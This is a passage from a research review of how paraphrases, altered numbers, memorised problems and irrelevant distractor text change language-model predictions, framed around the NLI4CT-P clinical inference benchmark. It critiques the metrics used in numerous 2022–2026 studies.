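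*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the clinical setting of NLI4CT-P. GPT-4o-mini reworded each of 200 multiple-choice medical questions in ten ways, for instance by expanding abbreviations or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. Of these rewordings, 1,761 passed checks by other models and a clinician. The researchers gave them to 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, about half of which had extra medical training.

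This study reports both an average and a worst case. The average is the share of paraphrases that change the chosen answer, and it ranged from 7% to 17% across models and data sets. The worst case is the share of questions on which at least one paraphrase turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse, and it ranged from 15% to 37%. On the DiagnosisQA data set, the models had a mean of 11% on the first measure and 27% on the second. If the changes were spread randomly across questions, with roughly nine paraphrases each, an 11% chance per paraphrase would have affected about 64% of questions. Part of the gap between 64% and 27% arises because the worst case doesn't count switches from one wrong option to another, but changes also seem to be concentrated in a minority of questions.

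Compression may make this worse, as it did for DistilBART. Alkaeed and colleagues ran the models with their parameters rounded to four bits to save memory, then repeated the test on eight of them at full precision. On DiagnosisQA, rounding raised the worst-case rate for seven of the eight, and the average increase was 4.5 points. On the other data set, it was only about one point.

Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, argue that compression can have the opposite effect. They measure agreement as the share of paraphrases that produce the most common answer. Agreement for Qwen3-0.6B rose from 23.8% to 55.9% after they removed about a third of the model's parameters and retrained it to imitate a larger model. Both authors work for SparseTech, which has a patent pending on this research.

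Their own smaller tests make that result look fragile. On 50 arithmetic questions with ten paraphrases each, agreement rose from 29.6% to 31.6%, but on 50 factual questions it fell from 44.0% to 23.2%. The measure also seems to count differences in the form of an answer as disagreement, which would help explain the low agreement. One example shows why stability is not enough. Asked for the largest planet, the original model gave various answers, including Jupiter, while the compressed one answered "the sun" to six of the ten paraphrases.

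### The newest models

There appear to be no published label-change rates for the strongest models of late 2026. The newest models with a comparable measure are GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini. In April 2026, *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) tested both, along with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini. Gu and Chen wrote 350 logic questions and four reformulations of each, and the models answered "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined".

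Light rewording, such as a switch to the passive voice, had little effect. Consistency was between 94.0% and 99.7%, so at most 6% of answers changed. (An appendix defines these figures as the share of pairs with two right answers. That cannot be correct, because one of them is higher than the same model's accuracy on the original questions, so they probably count matching answers.)

Logically equivalent rewrites, such as "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?", were harder. On double negations like this one, consistency ranged from 84.6% for GPT-5.4-mini to 98.0% for o4-mini. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but it answered all five versions correctly for only 60.3% of questions. Few people would phrase a question this way, so the result is more informative about logic than about everyday paraphrases.

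There is less evidence on other recent models. *Intelligent Multimodal Retrieval and Reasoning for Geospatial Knowledge Discovery* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 77 out of 100 on reworded questions and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 74, but not how many answers changed. Claude also wrote the paraphrases, which may have helped its score. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) reports that both models' answers stayed consistently similar in meaning when the prompts changed. However, it covers only 15 questions about bird flu, and answers with similar meanings can still have different labels.

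The table lists the main 2026 results by what they count. Only the results in the first two rows measure how a single paraphrase affects a choice among fixed answers.

| Study | Models | What counts as a change | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and Chen | Up to GPT-5.4 | The passive-voice version gets a different answer | 0.3% to 6% |
| Alkaeed and colleagues | Open, up to 8 billion parameters | One paraphrase gets a different answer | 7% to 17% |
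| Alkaeed and colleagues | Same | Any paraphrase changes whether the answer is right | 15% to 37% |
| Faghih and colleagues, July | GPT-4.1 only | The phrasings produce more than one label | 8% to 30% |
| Faghih and colleagues, October | More than 20, up to GPT-5.4-mini | Some phrasings are right and others wrong | 6% to 55% (medians) |
| Flouro and Chadwick | Qwen3-0.6B | An answer differs from the most common one | 76% |

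Even the first two rows are not a fair comparison of the models, because putting a short logic question into the passive voice is a milder change than rewording a patient's history.

### Which predictions change?

Alkaeed and colleagues found that reframing the question was among the most disruptive rewordings for nearly all models. Replacing clinical terms with everyday ones also changed many predictions, while expanding an abbreviation or switching between active and passive voice changed fewer. The result for voice agrees with Gu and Chen, who found high consistency for the passive voice.

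Low confidence can also signal that a paraphrase will change the prediction. Arakelyan and colleagues found that when a paraphrase changed the label, the model's probabilities were spread more evenly over the three labels than for the original. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) reports that, for a model that answers questions about medical images, a measure of uncertainty taken from a single answer predicted which answers would change. Given one answer that changed and one that did not, the measure was higher for the one that changed 82% of the time. Across whole models, however, Alkaeed and colleagues found only a weak link between how much a model's confidence varied and how often its answers changed.

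In the same study of medical images, the model's answers changed on 74% of items, an unusually high rate, although the model was 78.7% accurate. Accuracy limits how inconsistent a model can be, so if the questions had two possible answers, a single paraphrase could change this many only if accuracy on the paraphrases was below 48%. The figure presumably counts an item if any of several paraphrases changes the answer.

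Paraphrasing can also change predictions without noticeably changing a model's overall score. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about microscope slides. Paraphrasing changed 8% to 23% of their answers but had no detectable effect on accuracy.

### Do stronger models change their answers less?

Larger models usually change their predictions less often when the input is paraphrased, but much of the difference comes from their higher accuracy. The clearest evidence comes from the Qwen3 models in the July study by Faghih and colleagues. On GSM8K, the mismatch rate fell from 17.7% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 4.1% for the 32-billion-parameter model, while accuracy rose from 63% to 94%, which leaves less room for disagreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can be estimated from the published figures if answers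 count only as right or wrong. It is about 0.63 for the smallest model and 0.67 for the largest, so by this measure the improvement nearly disappears.

Faulty paraphrases may hide part of the real improvement. When the researchers kept only the paraphrases that GPT-5 also judged equivalent to the original, the mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but stayed at about 13% for GPT-3.5. A strong model makes few mistakes of its own, so a larger share of its apparent inconsistency comes from paraphrases that change the question. With the stricter filter, kappa is roughly 0.6 for the smallest Qwen3 model and 0.75 for the largest, so larger models do seem to be more stable than their accuracy alone would predict, at least on arithmetic.

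This pattern does not hold everywhere. On MedQA, the harder medical data set, Qwen3-8B-Biomedical had the highest accuracy of Alkaeed and colleagues' 16 models, at 72%, but also the highest worst-case rate, at 37%. Qwen2.5-1.5B had the lowest worst-case rate, at 15%. Its accuracy was only 29%, not far above guessing among five options, and a model that is wrong on every phrasing counts as stable. Similarly, Llama 3.1 8B had a mismatch rate of only 2.6% on SimpleQA, but it declined to answer about 95% of the questions.

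A better comparison is between models with the same average accuracy across phrasings. In the October study, GPT-5.4-mini and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B had nearly the same average accuracy on a test of calling software tools. But GPT-5.4-mini was right on all five phrasings 9.6 percentage points more often, and right on at least one 6.8 points less often, so the smaller model could do more of the tasks, but less reliably. A newer model can also be less consistent than its predecessor. On MMLU, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same average accuracy, but the older model was right on all five phrasings ten points more often.

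Extra reasoning before the answer has mixed effects. In the July study, it improved both accuracy and stability on average across the Qwen3 models. In the October study, it lowered the six Qwen3 models' accuracy on MMLU by an average of 3.0 points and the share of questions they answered correctly in every phrasing by 10.9 points. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose by 6.2 points, but that share still fell by 4.4 points. Gu and Chen found that reasoning raised the share of questions that GPT-5.4-mini got right in all five versions from 60.3% to 85.4%, while GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6%. GPT-5.4 handled nested negations much better with reasoning, but it wrongly answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions about words like "all" and "some".

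Stronger models can also fail on some paraphrases. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes a generator trained to find rewordings that keep the meaning but cause errors. Stronger models generally made fewer errors on any single paraphrase it produced, but they still failed on a noticeable share of questions when each question was scored on its worst paraphrase.

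## What happens when the numbers change?

In NLI4CT-P, a model should keep its answer when "14 days" becomes "2 weeks" (a numerical paraphrase) and reject the statement when "14 days" becomes "three hours" (a numerical contradiction).

Neither test means much alone. A program that accepts a statement only if its numbers appear in the trial report exactly as written would accept the statement with 14 days and reject the one with three hours. It would get a perfect score for faithfulness without being able to convert or compare quantities. But it would fail the consistency test, because it would also reject 2 weeks, which is the same as 14 days. A program that ignored numbers would pass the consistency test but fail the faithfulness test, because it would accept both 2 weeks and three hours.

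### Fourteen days and two weeks

Liu and Thoma give the most detailed error analysis. The 224 numerical paraphrases in the test come from 90 original statements. Their Mixtral system, which takes a majority vote over several chains of reasoning, correctly judged 81% of the originals (73 of 90) and 72% of the paraphrases.

No original has more than three numerical paraphrases, so the system must have judged the original correctly in between 173 and 196 pairs. It got the paraphrase wrong in 34 of those pairs, which means rewriting the number turned 17% to 20% of its right answers into wrong ones.

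Liu and Thoma sort the 34 errors into three groups of conversions: between fractions, decimals and percentages; between units of time, such as months to weeks; and between other units, such as milligrams to micrograms. For 17 of the 34, at least one of ten sampled chains was completely correct. They conclude that the model has the knowledge it needs but has difficulty using it. A correct chain is better evidence of knowledge than a correct label, which a coin toss would produce half the time. But one correct chain in ten does not show reliable knowledge, and a majority vote discards that chain.

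They also scored two simpler versions of the system, one that outputs only a label and one that writes a single chain. The table shows their published rates converted to numbers of correct answers.

| Type of item | Label only | One chain | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical paraphrase (224) | 166 | 164 | 162 |
| Numerical contradiction, original true (114) | 97 | 105 | 107 |
| Numerical contradiction, original false (162) | 155 | 155 | 160 |

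Written reasoning helped with changed quantities but not with converted ones. It may have made the model better at spotting a mismatch, or only more likely to answer "contradiction", which is the right answer to every item in the last two rows.

### When the paraphrase is wrong

Some of the 34 errors may not be errors, because Liu and Thoma found that several conversions were inexact. One changed 9 months to 36 weeks, although it is about 39 weeks, and another changed 6 months to 180 days. The model often rejected such statements because the two quantities were not equal.

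If a report gives a follow-up period of nine months and the statement gives 36 weeks, "contradiction" is a defensible answer, because nine months is about 39 weeks. The report supports the claim that follow-up lasted at least 36 weeks, but not that it lasted exactly 36. Most readers would probably accept 180 days as six months, but a three-week difference is harder to overlook in a trial protocol.

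Other paraphrases are faulty. One changed "over 1/2 patients" to "over 0.5 patients", which literally means more than half of one patient. Liu and Thoma list this among the paraphrases that the model has difficulty understanding, but the paraphrase itself seems to be at fault. They do not say how many of the 34 errors involve faulty conversions, so the real failure rate could be well below 17%. On items like these, a model that checks the arithmetic scores lower on consistency than one that doesn't.

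A numerical contradiction can also change more than one number. In the example with the impossible dose of 1,000 g, the original says that over half of the patients responded to treatment, and the report gives 53%. The altered version changes the dose and also raises the response threshold to 66%. A model could reject it because of either change, so the item cannot show which number led to the rejection.

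Difficulty with numbers also varies between models. *Assessing the Difficulty of Inference Types in Natural Language Inference* (Aguiar, Zweigenbaum and Naderi, 2026) added 1,949 annotations to the clinical data, marking which of 17 types of inference each item requires. Mixtral and Flan-T5-XL performed worse on numerical inferences, while three Qwen models had more trouble with logical ones. Some of Liu and Thoma's findings may therefore be specific to Mixtral.

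For newer models, converting a number seems easier than calculating with it. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on short isolated tasks. All three did better on a group of tasks that included comparing numbers and converting formats than on arithmetic and digit manipulation. The gap averaged about 19 percentage points and grew to 27 when the numbers were unusually long.

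### Two effects of changing a number

Jullien and colleagues say that research on arithmetic word problems inspired their two scores. In that research, *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning* (Stolfo, Jin and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways the numbers in a problem can affect a model's prediction. The numbers determine the correct answer, so the prediction should change when that answer does. But the numbers may also affect the prediction in ways unrelated to the correct answer, for instance because some are more common in the model's training data.

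To separate the two, Stolfo and colleagues change the numbers with and without changing the correct answer. Suppose a school has 13 buildings with 10 classrooms each, which makes 130 classrooms. If it has 65 buildings with 2 classrooms each, the answer is still 130. If it has 20 buildings with 5 classrooms each, the answer is 100. Let r be the model's prediction for the first problem and r′ its prediction for a changed one. The two effects are:

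Direct effect = share of pairs with r ≠ r′ when the correct answer stays the same

Total effect = share of pairs with r ≠ r′ when the correct answer changes

A model that answers 130, 130 and 100 has a direct effect of 0 and a total effect of 1 on these pairs, which is ideal. If it instead answers 120 for the 65 buildings, its direct effect is 1. Stolfo and colleagues call a model robust if its direct effect is low and sensitive if its total effect is high.

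The direct effect is 1 minus consistency. The total effect resembles faithfulness, but it includes problems that the model first got wrong and counts any change of answer, right or wrong. Because the possible answers run from 1 to 300, a model that guessed at random would change its answer nearly every time and score close to 1 on both effects, while a model that always gave the same answer would score 0 on both. The useful quantity is therefore the total effect minus the direct effect, which is about zero for both models. The equivalent for NLI4CT-P would be faithfulness plus consistency minus 1, which is zero for a model that always answers "entailment" and zero on average for one that tosses a coin.

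Stolfo and colleagues tested 13 models, from small versions of GPT-2 to GPT-3. The models had to answer without any written working. Most of the smaller models changed their predictions about as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it changed. The smallest model tended to predict round numbers such as 10, 20 and 30, regardless of the numbers in the problem. The best version of GPT-3 had a direct effect of only 0.17, and its predictions nearly always changed when the correct answer did.

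However, its direct effect rose to 0.87 when the problem had three numbers instead of two. Stolfo and colleagues describe this as brittleness, but the model can have answered both versions correctly in at most 13% of pairs. It may have been unable to do the longer sums without writing out the steps, in which case its wrong answers would vary with the numbers. Changing the numbers can also change the difficulty even when the answer stays the same. For example, 13 × 10 is easier than 65 × 2 because multiplying by ten only requires adding a zero.

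They also measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The large GPT-3 models often kept the same answer even when that probability changed considerably. Consistency as NLI4CT-P defines it would not capture these changes.

### School problems with new numbers

Changing the numbers in a word problem is like changing the premise in NLI. The model has to work from the text it is given, because an answer remembered from training will usually be wrong.

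The best-known test of this kind is GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues published in 2024. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K into templates and filled each template with new names and numbers 50 times, producing 5,000 problems. The 25 models they tested generally did worse on the new versions. The researchers took this as a sign that language models match patterns instead of reasoning.

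That conclusion has not held up well, even for the models of the time. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the original models, all open and with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Its analysis allows each of the 100 templates to differ in difficulty, because 50 variants of one problem are not 50 independent observations. Only eight models showed a statistically significant drop. The other 12 may still have had a drop too small to detect with 100 original problems.

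Długosz and colleagues also found that the new numbers tended to be larger than the old ones, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range did not increase significantly. To account for this, Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each problem. A problem with the numbers 5 and 20 scores 2, and one with 50 and 200 scores 4. Once the analysis included this score, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

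The cause of the drop seems to differ between models. Microsoft's phi-2 did worse on the new versions when it calculated in words, but not when it wrote Python code for a computer to run, which suggests that its arithmetic is weak. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B did worse only with the original prompt, and larger numbers made little or no difference. Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation for these two models' drops except patterns learned from training data.

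Newer models lose little accuracy on this test. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems and their originals. Accuracy fell from 97.9% on the originals to 96.6% on the new versions. Of the 979 problems the model solved in their original form, it also solved the new versions of 961 (98.2%) and failed the other 18. It solved five new versions whose originals it had failed.

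Arithmetic is probably not the cause of the remaining errors, because writing code did not help. When the model had to write a single program for each problem, it went from right to wrong on 31 pairs. This method failed on nine of the 11 variants of one problem. In the original version, Allan has 40 cannoli and twice as much corn, then buys 60 more cannoli and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". This could mean 40 fewer than the 60 he bought or 40 fewer than the 100 he now has, so at least some of the failures may be due to ambiguous wording.

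GSM-Symbolic scores for larger 2026 models are also available but hard to interpret. Ni reports 96.8% for GPT-5.4 and only 75.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored higher (85.5%) on a version made harder by an extra clause. It seems unlikely that Opus is 20 points worse than Haiku at school arithmetic, so the low score may be due to the prompt or the way the answers were extracted. Ni does not give scores on the original problems, so these results cannot show whether accuracy dropped when the problems were changed.

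### A harder sum or a remembered answer?

A lower score on new numbers has at least two possible causes: the new arithmetic may be harder, or the model may have memorized something about the original problem during training. In one GSM8K problem, Judy teaches 5 dance classes every weekday and 8 on Saturday, with 15 students in each class who pay $15 each. She makes (5 × 5 + 8) × 15 × 15 = $7,425 a week. If she teaches 7 classes every weekday instead, she makes $9,675, and the arithmetic is about as easy, so a model that still answers $7,425 is probably repeating a memorized answer. If she teaches 3,124,213 classes every weekday, the method is the same but the arithmetic is much harder, so a wrong answer could be just a calculation error.

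*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes a test that changes exactly one number in a problem the model can solve and checks whether the model's answer changes to match. In *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025) rewrote 100 GSM8K problems at six levels. At the first level, each new number has as many digits as the old one, and at the sixth, many of the numbers are in the millions.

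They also separated errors of method from errors of calculation. They had GPT-4o translate each wrong solution into Python code that followed the same steps, then ran the code. If it produced the right answer, they counted the error as a miscalculation or a miscopied number. Otherwise, they counted it as an error of method. In a manual check of 200 responses, this procedure had classified 197 correctly.

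Replacing the numbers with others of the same length raised the rate of wrong methods by 6 percentage points for Gemma 2 2B and 4 points for Mistral 7B, which may be a sign that these models had memorised problems. The rate rose by only about 1 point for GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B, and fell by 2 points for two other models. From the first level to the sixth, it rose another 14 points for Gemma and hardly at all for GPT-4o.

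Larger numbers surprisingly led models to use wrong methods, even though the correct method does not change. Shrestha and colleagues suspect that the models had rarely seen such numbers, because about 95% of the numbers in GSM8K are below 1,000. The larger numbers also make the problems unrealistic. If a question says that someone teaches three million dance classes a day, a model might reasonably treat its first reading as a mistake.

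The clearest evidence of memorisation comes from MATH, a benchmark of American school competition problems with separate training and test sets. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) took 279 of its hardest problems, 164 from the training set and 115 from the test set, and changed each one slightly, usually by altering a number, so that the answer was different but the same method still worked. Scores should fall on both sets if the changed problems were simply harder, but mainly on the training set if models had memorised the originals.

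| Model | Training set, original | Training set, changed | Test set, original | Test set, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 32% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | 35% | 24% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 61% | 64% | 63% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63% | 57% | 67% | 60% |
| o1-mini | 94% | 93% | 95% | 97% |

MetaMath-13B solved nearly a third of the training problems, but after the numbers changed it did no better on them than on the test problems, so most of its apparent skill came from memorization. Llama and GPT-4o show the same pattern more weakly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell about as much on both sets, so memorization of the training set does not explain its drop. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, had no overall drop.

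Other methods also find memorised test problems in small models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 20% of 500 MATH problems after seeing only the first 60% of each question, compared with 51% when it saw the whole question. The model probably could not have guessed that many of the missing endings. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives four small models contamination scores on GSM8K, which are meant to detect memorised test problems. The highest was 78%, compared with 1.3% for an older model used as a baseline. After a minimal change to the text, the score was zero for every model. This suggests that the models had memorised the exact wording, but it does not show how much their accuracy depended on memorisation.

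### Competition problems and remembered methods

On harder problems, the strongest models of 2025 still scored slightly lower when the numbers changed. *VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) created up to five numerical variants of problems from the AMC and AIME, two American mathematics competitions. OpenAI's o4-mini-high scored 93.4% on the 2025 AIME and averaged 87.0% on the variants. On the 2024 AIME, its score fell from 91.8% to 89.0%. Each exam has only 30 problems, so these drops amount to about two problems in 2025 and one in 2024.

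The study's headline figures are much larger, mostly because they are based on a stricter rule that counts a problem as solved only if the model gets every variant right. Under this rule, six models with 7 billion parameters lost an average of 47.9% of their AMC score. When scores were averaged over the variants instead, the same models lost about 15%.

The strict scores show that errors cluster on certain problems. o4-mini-high averaged 87% on the 2025 AIME variants. If its errors were independent, it would get all five variants of a problem right only about half the time. Its strict score, the share of problems with all five right, was 76.7%, so it mostly solved either all the variants of a problem or few of them. The errors seem to come more from problems that are too hard for the model than from particular numbers.

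Huang and colleagues also wrote a second version of each of their 279 problems, with small edits that make the original solution method fail. All 18 models did worse on these versions, and o1-mini's accuracy fell from 94% to 78%. Because the new problems are harder by design, the drop alone is weak evidence that the models relied on memory, and their wrong answers are more informative.

In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them are chosen at random. The probability that the three sit next to each other is 1/12. In the new version, the three are chosen in order, and the second must sit next to both the first and the third. The person seated in the middle is chosen second in only two of the six possible orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in 10 of 20 attempts. In about three of the ten failures, it treated the new condition as the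 old one and followed the old solution.

Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors and attributed about 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude's to memorised methods of this kind. They expect the share to grow as models make fewer ordinary mistakes. Such memorisation could also help explain why examples in the prompt sometimes make models do worse. When the researchers included the original problem and its solution, some models missed the small change to the problem and copied the original solution.

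## What happens when irrelevant text is added?

NLI4CT-P's consistency score is based on 4,136 pairs. In 1,500 of them, the statement has an appended medical definition, which is meant to leave the label unchanged. In an example from Liu and Thoma, the original statement is that over half of the patients responded to treatment, which the report supports. The added text defines a rare bladder tumor and ends with "most tumors are benign". Their system sampled ten chains of reasoning about the combined text, and seven ended in "contradiction".

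All three versions of the fine-tuned Mixtral model did worst on definitions. The table gives accuracies because the organisers' scoring error also affected these figures. The middle column is derived from the published results for the other types of change.

| Version | With a definition | All other label-preserving items | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| One chain of reasoning | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
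| Majority vote over several chains | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

Reasoning first helped on the other items taken together and hurt on the definitions, by enough to lower the overall score.

Half of the 1,500 statements are false, so a model that answered "contradiction" whenever it saw a definition would score 0.50. The majority vote scored not much higher. Its F1 of 0.80 on the original statements implies an accuracy between 75% and 83%, so adding definitions lowered its accuracy by 18 to 26 percentage points. The label-only version lost between 7 and 17 points.

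Most of the errors were probably true statements that the system rejected. It rejected 84% to 90% of the contradiction rephrasings. If it rejected false statements with definitions at the same rate, it accepted only 25% to 30% of true statements with definitions, compared with at least two thirds of the true originals. Liu and Thoma likewise say that their model often answers "contradiction" when a statement contains information missing from the report, even if that information is correct.

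### Is "contradiction" a mistake?

That tendency may reflect a stricter reading of the task rather than brittleness. A report entails two claims joined together only if it entails both. The report on response to treatment supports the claim about the patients but contains nothing about bladder tumors, so under strict entailment it does not entail the combined statement.

Jullien and colleagues anticipate this objection. They concede that a reader cannot verify the definitions from the reports, but they regard the definitions as universally true and neutral towards the premise. Adding such a definition does not change what a statement claims about the trial, so the label should stay the same.

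This convention is reasonable, and many human readers would probably follow it without being told. It works best for pure definitions, which are true because of what the words mean. But "Most tumors are benign" is a factual claim, and out of context it is unclear which tumors it is about. In the thesaurus, it presumably refers to the rare bladder tumor. If it follows a sentence about patients in a breast cancer trial, a reader could easily take it to be about those patients' tumors, which would make it false.

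The strict reading doesn't make "contradiction" correct either, since nothing in the report conflicts with the definition. The answer in ordinary three-label NLI would be "neutral", but NLI4CT-P has no such label, so a strict reader has to pick the less bad of two options. The prompt can affect which one a model picks. Aguiar and colleagues asked their models whether the statement was true based on the premise, with "Yes" and "No" as the options, and "No" is a natural answer when part of a statement lacks support.

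The convention also affects which score the items count towards. Under the strict reading, the 750 true statements with definitions would no longer be entailed, so they would count towards faithfulness instead of consistency. A "contradiction" prediction that now lowers a model's consistency would then raise its faithfulness.

An extra instruction in the prompt, to take general medical definitions as given and judge only the claims about the trial, could help separate the two explanations. A model that was reading strictly should then accept the true statements again, while a model confused by the extra text should still make many of the same errors. The test would be imperfect because the instruction also reveals that some of the text is irrelevant, and a model fine-tuned on one prompt format may ignore a new instruction.

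A third label, "not stated in the report", would also help. A strict reader would choose it for true statements with definitions and keep "contradiction" for false ones. If a model still answered "contradiction" to the true ones, strictness would not explain its answer. Researchers could also add the definition to the trial report as well as to the statement. The report would then support every part of a true statement, so even a strict reader should accept it.

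Without such a test, the low scores on definitions are weak evidence of brittleness. The harm from reasoning fits both explanations. A model that checks a statement claim by claim is more likely to notice the unsupported claim, but a longer chain also gives it more chances to make a mistake. Aguiar and colleagues suggest that long prompts may also be a problem. Their fine-tuned RoBERTa models performed about equally well on paraphrases and definitions, but they were right on only about 56% of all items, so they had little ability for a definition to disrupt.

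### Additions that need no evidence

The 2018 stress tests avoid this dispute by adding tautologies, which are true regardless of the premise. Naik and colleagues keep the original labels because, in propositional logic, joining a tautology to a claim with "and" gives an equivalent claim, so its relation to the premise stays the same. They made three versions of the MultiNLI development set and tested six neural networks of the time on them.

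| Addition | Where | Accuracy of the six models |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 64% to 74% |
| "and true is true" | End of the statement | 47% to 58% |
| "and false is not true" | End of the statement | 40% to 52% |
| "and true is true", five times | End of the premise | 48% to 64% |

The added text is odd, but it did not confuse people much. Their labels matched the official ones for 91% of the statements with "and true is true" added and 85% of the items with longer premises, which is about the usual rate of agreement for this kind of data.

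The two additions to the statement are almost the same length, but the one containing "not" lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 10 points more than the other did. Much of the drop in that test therefore came from the word "not", which the models associated with contradiction, rather than from the extra length. The model that was most accurate on the original items was the least accurate on both tests.

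A more important difference from NLI4CT-P is that the third test adds text to the premise. A text that supports a statement still supports it after someone adds an unrelated fact. The statement needs no new evidence, so a strict reader has no reason to change the answer. Distractor tests with word problems have the same advantage, since they add the sentence to the information given rather than to the claim to be checked.

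### Distractors in word problems

The best-known of these tests date from 2023 and 2024. Golsefid's *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) describes two of them. Shi and colleagues inserted irrelevant sentences into school arithmetic problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues, who created GSM-Symbolic, found that adding a single clause that only seemed relevant could cut accuracy by up to 65%.

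Later tests varied the amount of irrelevant material. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) describes a benchmark of word problems with one to 15 irrelevant items. On five-step problems, the share of Grok-3-Beta's solutions with correct steps fell from 43% with one irrelevant item to 19% with 15. All six models became less accurate as the number of items grew, and the decline was steeper for problems with more steps. Final-answer accuracy fell less than step accuracy, so a test that checks only answers may understate the effect.

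In *BanglaMATH* (2025), which uses Bangla school math problems for grades 6 to 8, adding just two irrelevant details lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20%.

### Wrong answers and longer ones

Reasoning models can react to irrelevant text by answering wrongly or by writing more before they answer. Only the first reaction would affect a consistency score.

In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for sentences that would cause errors when added to any maths problem. They had GPT-4o propose changes to problems and tested them first on DeepSeek V3, which is cheaper to run than their target, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. R1 also failed on 114 of the 574 altered problems that V3 got wrong. The researchers checked the successful changes by hand and found that only 60% had kept the meaning of the original problem.

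They then selected three additions that would fit any problem. One is advice to save at least 20% of earnings, and another is a statement that cats sleep for most of their lives. The third is the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?", which is more a hint at a wrong answer than an irrelevant sentence.

On 225 new problems, R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, or from about three problems to ten, which is the basis for the paper's claim that the additions triple the risk of error. But the higher figure counts a problem as failed if any of the three additions led to a wrong answer. If R1 has a 1.5% chance of error on each attempt, three attempts could give a combined rate of up to 4.4% even if the additions had no effect.

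When each text was added separately, the hint doubled R1's error rate, the savings advice multiplied it by 1.7, and the fact about cats had no effect. For a smaller model distilled from R1, the cat fact multiplied the error rate by 1.24. Yet the abstract states that the cat fact more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer.

Longer responses were much more common than wrong ones. After irrelevant text was added, R1's response was more than 1.5 times as long as before in 28% of cases and more than twice as long in 16%. These figures were 26% and 10% for OpenAI's o1, and 42% and 33% for the distilled model. Some of this is probably chance, because response length also varies when a model solves the same problem twice.

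The extra text's resemblance to the question seems to matter more than its length. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added three kinds of distractor to 11 benchmarks: an unrelated document, an unrelated chat history, or a passage that a language model had written to resemble the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the 2025 AIME fell from 87.7% to between 81% and 83% with each kind. On questions that require combining several documents, an unrelated document lowered its score only from 84% to 81%, but a passage written to resemble the question lowered it to 33%. The more closely a distractor resembled the question, the longer the models reasoned and the less accurate they became. Longer distractors did not lead to longer reasoning.

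The paper's most striking figure is a drop of about 80% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The drop is this large partly because the researchers averaged scores using the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down sharply. The model's score on one of the 11 benchmarks fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary average, its drop is about 45%, which is still large.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) offers an explanation of how more reasoning can make answers worse. Its test problems include simple counting questions with irrelevant details. One question mentions a cat and a dog, then gives a 46% probability that they have certain weights. In their written reasoning, models were first distracted by such details, then considered a simpler answer, but finally returned to the details and answered incorrectly.

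### Graded tests in 2026

Some recent models can ignore a lot of irrelevant text when the task is easy for them. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (November 2026) tested open models on four-step deductions with up to 128 irrelevant rules added. Most models stayed accurate with 32 irrelevant rules, and several, including Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20b, made no errors even with 128. DeepSeek-R1-14B's accuracy fell to 65% with 64. Training for reasoning did not reliably help, since models without it, such as Gemma 3 27B, also had perfect scores.

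In August, Golsefid published a broader test based on the 100 school problems behind GSM-Symbolic. A language model altered each problem in seven ways and at up to five levels of severity, and 4,473 of the 5,673 altered problems passed automatic checks and were included. Two of the seven ways add irrelevant material. "Context interference" inserts plausible but irrelevant sentences (605 tests), and "context load" pads the problem with material on the same topic that isn't needed to solve it (737 tests).

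One check is whether the altered problem entails the original. Adding text is unlikely to break entailment in that direction. The original usually does not entail the altered problem, because it lacks the added facts. A strict reader would reject a statement that includes a definition in NLI4CT-P for the same reason. The one-way check is appropriate here because the additions are part of the problem, and the model does not have to verify them.

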